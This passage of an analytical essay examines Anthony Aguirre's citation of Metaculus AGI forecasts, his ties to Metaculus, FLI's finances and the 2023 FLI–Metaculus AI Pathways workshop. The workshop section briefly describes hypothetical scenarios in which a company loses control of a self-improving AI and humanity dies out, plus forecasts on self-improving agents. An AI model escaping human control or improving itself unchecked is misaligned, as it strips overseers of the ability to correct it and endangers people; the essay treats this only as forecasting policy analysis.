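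Each of the two ranges also joins forecasts for two different systems, though it is easy to misread as uncertainty about a single date. In December 2024, users answering Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave the weaker system an even chance of being devised by December 2026. In February 2025, Metaculus users gave the stronger one an even chance by April 2030. Those dates were a little under two years and a little over five years after the essay came out, which explains "two to five". The range for a 25% chance fits the same pattern, with some rounding.

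"Expert predictors" is also a generous description. Anyone who registers can answer the questions, and about 1,500 people had answered each one. Many of them have excellent records, but the community prediction is not limited to their forecasts.

The definitions also differ. Aguirre defined full AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, and noted that no single person can do this. The stronger Metaculus system has to pass only tests that some people can pass, so it could qualify without being able to run a company, which is one of Aguirre's examples of what full AGI could do. It also needs abilities outside Aguirre's definition. According to Longterm Wiki, the tests include robotics as well as academic and programming benchmarks, so a system that could not control a robot would fail, however capable it was otherwise.

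A table in the essay classes OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which were already on the market, as examples of weak AGI, so by Aguirre's own definition weak AGI had arrived before he cited a forecast of its arrival.

The forecasts have since moved a good deal:

| System | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | December 2024 | September 2025 | December 2026 |
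| Weaker | October 2025 | April 2026 | September 2027 |
| Weaker | June 2026 | November 2026 | June 2028 |
| Weaker | Second half of 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 |
| Stronger | February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 |
| Stronger | August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 |
| Stronger | October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 |
| Stronger | Second half of 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 |

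Five months after the essay appeared, Metaculus users put the date for a 50% chance of the stronger system more than two years later than before. If Aguirre had written in October 2025, the same method would have given a 50% chance within about two to eight years. With the latest figures, it gives about one to four years. His claim fairly rounded the forecasts at the time and is again close to the latest ones, but it would have given someone reading it in late 2025 the wrong idea of what Metaculus users thought.

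The weaker system has already taken longer than earlier forecasts predicted. In July 2023, The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that Metaculus users expected it in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than they had forecast in early 2020. The question was still open after January 2026, and in June users expected to wait another two years. Few developers would train a system for this odd set of tests, so the delay does not mean that AI progress was slow.

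### Can a founder fairly cite the site?

There is a good case that Aguirre can cite Metaculus as evidence even though he co-founded it. Metaculus publishes the criteria for each question, so anyone can compare them with the claim he made. With some 1,500 forecasters on a question, one person's forecast barely affects the median. Others cite the site too, including the campaign group PauseAI, which uses the weak AGI forecast on its page *Timelines to AGI*. Aguirre has also cited forecasts that make AI look less urgent. In the argument over the contest, he used Metaculus to show that takeoff might be slow.

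A founder can affect how a question is written and resolved, as well as its median forecast. Metaculus credits the weak AGI question to Anthony (2020), who is very probably Aguirre. He therefore probably wrote the test used in one of the forecasts he cited, and as its author he would help settle any dispute about whether a system has passed it.

As an advocate, Aguirre also chose which forecasts to mention. He cited Metaculus on when AGI will arrive but not on what will follow, which is the more disputed part of his argument. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus users put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. The scoring rewards low forecasts of extinction, and Aguirre was also worried about war, mass unemployment and the loss of human control. Still, readers who trust the site on dates might want to know its users' forecasts about the consequences.

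None of this makes the citation improper. But Aguirre was using the site's reputation to support a political argument, and he should have disclosed his connection with the site in the essay, if only in a sentence.

It is harder to judge how informative the forecasters' track records are about AGI, because neither AGI question has an outcome yet and the evidence has to come from other questions. Even the shorter-term AI questions have not always resolved on time. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, from 2021, includes a note that the person who wrote many of the overdue questions planned to settle up to 40 of them within weeks. Eighteen months later, this had not happened. According to Open Philanthropy, the study covered 64 AI questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

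In 2023 a critic claimed that Metaculus had done little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about AI. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who both worked for Metaculus, replied that May with an analysis of all the site's AI forecasts. They disputed that a Brier score of 0.207 was close to a coin flip, which would score 0.25. A well-calibrated forecaster who put 71% on the likelier answer to every question would expect a score of about 0.206. So 0.207 shows some skill, but it is much worse than the average of 0.117 that Laughlin had once reported for yes-or-no questions of all kinds. Mühlbacher and Scoblic also found that the forecasts beat simple baselines, and that users did better when the answer was a number or a date.

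These results overrepresent questions that resolve early. Open Philanthropy's own study covered 111 questions about AI progress from a Metaculus tournament, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, only 69 had a clear outcome. Good scores on those would give more reason to trust forecasts of next year's benchmarks than forecasts of a date in the 2030s.

Newer evidence on whether forecasting skill in other subjects carries over to AI comes from forecasts made elsewhere. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on world events, underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached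 94% by September. Alexander called AI a "forecasting anomaly" for this reason. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them that its AI agents had found.

Forecasters have sometimes been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for three other benchmarks were also fairly close, although the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

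If Metaculus users share the superforecasters' bias, AGI may arrive sooner than they expect. That would strengthen Aguirre's case for acting quickly, but would also mean that "proven track-records" were a poor reason to trust their forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

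## Roles, money and missions in 2026

When Aguirre cited Metaculus in *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025, he was running FLI and someone else was running Metaculus. A month earlier, Filan had introduced him as the one man behind both organizations. That roughly describes how they began, though both had other founders, but not who manages them now. If one organization steers the other, there should be some sign of it, such as shared leadership, money passing between them, or one choosing the other's questions or editing what it publishes.

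### Who runs each organization

Aguirre has been an officer or director of FLI since 2014, but for years FLI did not pay him. Its tax filings, which ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer* collects, show how the job grew:

| Year of filing | Aguirre's title | Pay from FLI, without benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | Director | $0 |
| 2020 | Secretary | $0 |
| 2021 | Secretary | $62,118 |
| 2022 | Executive director and board secretary | $391,144 |
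| 2023 | Executive director and board treasurer | $466,686 |
| 2024 | Executive director and board secretary | $474,839 |

Max Tegmark was president in all of these filings. By April 2026, the biography on FLI's website, *Anthony Aguirre*, gave Aguirre's position as "President and CEO". In July, FLI's staff page, *Our people*, listed Tegmark as founder and chair, with the other three founders also on the board. Aguirre therefore probably took over the title of president between the start of 2025 and April 2026. His work may not have changed much, since the text of the April biography and FLI's June accounts still called him executive director.

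Deger Turan became chief executive of Metaculus in 2024, according to *Vehbi Deger Turan* (Federation of American Scientists). Turan came from the AI Objectives Institute, where the main project was a platform to help under-resourced communities communicate with government officials. Before that, Turan founded a company that forecast shifts in public opinion and consumer demand. Neither Turan nor the previous chief executive, Gaia Dempsey, is among the 38 people on FLI's staff list.

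Aguirre's position at Metaculus is unclear. Two biographies, OECD's *Anthony Aguirre* and Silicon Flatirons' *Anthony Aguirre*, call him its president. Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* calls him president of a physics charity but only a cofounder of Metaculus, and FLI's biography calls him "a creator" of the site. The first three are undated and all four use his old FLI title, so any of them could be out of date. The OECD page also lists an article he co-wrote in November 2022, when Dempsey was chief executive, so "president" may never have meant running the company day to day.

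Metaculus has shares. Dan, then its chief technology officer, advertised jobs that paid partly in equity soon after the company adopted its public-benefit charter. Founders usually keep a stake, but private companies do not have to publish a list of shareholders, and public records do not show whether Aguirre owns part of Metaculus or sits on its board. This matters because a director or large shareholder can help choose the chief executive without having any other job at the company, and a shareholder could gain financially when FLI draws attention to the site.

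### FLI's money

FLI took in $45.4 million in 2025 and spent $46.2 million, according to its audited *Financial Statements*, which the auditor signed on June 16, 2026. The Lightcone Foundation gave $45,197,838 of that income, and all other donors together gave about $37,000.

Aguirre sits on Lightcone's board, and FLI set Lightcone up with a $162.6 million grant, according to the grants database Kindora. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but that cannot be right, because FLI's grants that year totaled only $26.7 million. The only year with large enough grants is 2022, when FLI gave away $372.7 million, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. FLI therefore seems to have moved a large part of its assets to Lightcone that year, and it now seems to rely on money from Lightcone.

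Most of that money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave FLI a large quantity of Shiba Inu tokens in 2021. FLI sold them for about $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. On its funding page, FLI calls the gift unconditional and credits it with helping to guarantee its independence.

According to the 2025 accounts, the executive director also sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits: Lightcone, the Future of Life Foundation, Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, Wise Ancestors and the Windfall Trust. The accounts list what FLI and its related organizations owed each other at year-end, in amounts from $2,883 to $959,308. They do not mention Metaculus.

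FLI could still have paid Metaculus. The list of boards covers only nonprofits, so it would leave out Metaculus, a company, even if Aguirre chaired it. The balances cover only debts outstanding on December 31, so they would not include a bill that FLI paid in November. FLI also spent $2.0 million on "contracts and awards" and $4.4 million on legal and professional services without naming the recipients. A contract the size of Open Philanthropy's first one with Metaculus, $100,000, would be 5% of the spending on contracts and awards.

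A large payment would be easier to detect, because American accounting rules require an organization to disclose material dealings with related parties, which can include companies. If Aguirre has significant influence over Metaculus, a big contract in 2025 should have appeared in FLI's accounts. If he no longer has any, FLI would not have had to name Metaculus.

The evidence for earlier years is thinner. Kindora lists 24 FLI grants totaling about $220 million, none of them to Metaculus. But FLI's accounts show at least $409 million in grants for 2022, 2023 and 2025 alone, so the list omits nearly half of the money, or more. FLI's own *2024 Grants* page covers only some of that year's awards. FLI's tax filing for 2022 reports transactions that involved a conflict of interest, but ProPublica's summary does not name the other party.

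FLI has helped Metaculus indirectly by funding the Improve the News Foundation, whose news articles gave Metaculus forecasts a wider audience. Kindora lists three FLI grants to the foundation, totaling $8.3 million. But Open Philanthropy, which lists nearly $11.9 million in awards to Metaculus, is a much more likely source of financial influence over the company than FLI.

### The workshop that FLI and Metaculus ran together

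The clearest case of FLI helping to choose Metaculus's questions is AI Pathways, a two-day workshop in spring 2023, soon after the pause letter. In its report that May, Metaculus called the project a partnership with FLI to help US policymakers deal with the risks of advanced AI. About 20 people took part, some experts on AI or policy and others "Pro Forecasters", whom Metaculus recruits for their forecasting records.

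Metaculus's AI team and FLI's policy team began by writing four scenarios for 2030:

- Society chooses to stop at systems not much stronger than GPT-4, and enforces the limit.
- An international body controls a single superintelligence and prevents anyone from building a rival.
- Companies compete, people hand over more and more decisions to AI, and the human population starts to fall without most people knowing.
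- A company secretly uses AI to improve AI, loses control of it, and humanity dies out.

Experts then identified developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organizers ranked these, matched the top twenty or so with possible government policies or agreements between AI companies, and wrote forecasting questions about them.

FLI therefore influenced what the forecasters considered. The stated aim, to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, was also in line with FLI's own aims. But the answers were often discouraging for a group campaigning for a pause. The median forecast was a 15% chance that the US would restrict computing capacity by 2027, and a 16% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring openness about large training runs. Participants gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity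 by 2030. They gave an 80% chance of a "moderate" AI catastrophe by then, but a disaster could qualify just by prompting one senior official of a major power to express concern publicly.

One result looked better for regulation. It concerned AI agents that might improve the software around them by repeatedly calling on a language model. Participants put the chance of this at 90% without restrictions on such calls and 67% with them, and they gave the restrictions a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027. The overall chance of self-improvement is then:

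0.07 × 0.67 + 0.93 × 0.90 = 0.884, or about 88%

If a campaign raised the chance of the restrictions from 7% to 17%, the overall chance of self-improvement would fall by two percentage points, to about 86%. Metaculus called this a potentially high-impact policy for anyone who worries about self-improving agents, and the drop could matter a lot if the danger is great enough.

The calculation assumes that the restrictions cause the whole difference between 90% and 67%. Conditional forecasts can't show this, because a world that adopts a policy may also differ in other ways. The participants thought limits on computing power were three times as likely after a moderate catastrophe (30% against 10%). If governments act mainly when AI has already become more dangerous, the forecasts could understate how much the restrictions help. An average of only five or six people answered each question, so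 one person changing their mind could move the median.

The report does not disclose who paid for the workshop. Will Aldred wrote it for Metaculus, with feedback from Dempsey and four others, and it describes itself as a Metaculus project. This suggests FLI helped design the exercise but did not control the published account.

Metaculus's general rules also give it control over the wording of questions. Metaculus appoints the moderators and treats proposed questions as "suggestions" that it can edit freely. Aguirre can still have influence through other organizations. He gave input to a separate project, also called AI Pathways, in which the Foresight Institute described two possible futures for AI up to 2035. Foresight then worked with Metaculus to publish questions about the main milestones, with $5,000 in prizes for comments.

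### Campaigning and forecasting

The 2025 accounts describe FLI's purpose in much the same words as in 2014, but FLI's staff list looks more like a campaign's. Twenty of its 38 staff work on policy, including one who builds coalitions with labor groups, and another employee is a liaison to American religious communities. No one has forecasting in their job title. In 2025 FLI spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than the $5.0 million it spent on payroll.

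FLI opposes building superintelligence and grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In March 2026 it endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The declaration's website opens with the logos of more than 40 organizations, including teachers' and actors' unions, Christian groups, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies, but not Metaculus. There are no known Metaculus questions about the declaration or the index, although the 2023 workshop covered policies of the kind FLI supports.

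Buterin dislikes this turn. In March 2026 he said that he was no longer closely aligned with FLI, because it had moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy around AI. He had expected it to raise only $10 million to $25 million from his tokens. Ergin reports in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI’s Shift In Strategy* that Buterin would rather see open-source technology to defend against such risks. FLI still funds some other work, since Kindora's list includes grants for research on nuclear war and for protecting biodiversity, but the staff list supports Buterin's main point. The dispute also shows that his gift made FLI independent enough to adopt a strategy that its largest donor opposed.

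Metaculus's mission is to help people "model, understand, predict, and navigate" important problems, without favoring any particular solution. It publishes forecasts and sells tournaments, private versions of the site and the services of its Pro Forecasters. Someone who forecasts a 15% chance of limits on computing power may think such limits are essential or foolish.

The choice of subjects is less neutral. In November 2026 the site's stated priorities were science, technology, effective altruism, AI, health and geopolitics, and questions on other subjects might have to wait. In 2022 Dempsey had named AI, climate change and nuclear security as main areas. AI is still listed by name, while climate change and nuclear security are not, though they could fit under science and geopolitics.

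Much of the site's AI work in 2026 is about how well AI can forecast, which has little to do with FLI's campaigns. Its FutureEval project runs tournaments for AI forecasting programs, or "bots", and compares them with professionals. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring results. Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on topical questions. On August 20 a bot called laertes led the summer edition with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville reported these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a year after arguing that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has been working with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting AI. For the fall edition, Metaculus (2026) offered $5,000 in prizes, and another $2,500 if the community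 prediction beat a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras.

This progress could hurt Metaculus's business, since customers may not want to pay for professional forecasters if a bot does as well. It could also make FLI less dependent on Metaculus. Alexander expects general-purpose models to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026, which would let FLI get its own forecasts on almost any subject. But a campaign for new laws mostly needs conditional forecasts, like those from the 2023 workshop, and Alexander says AI forecasters have yet to prove they can make these.
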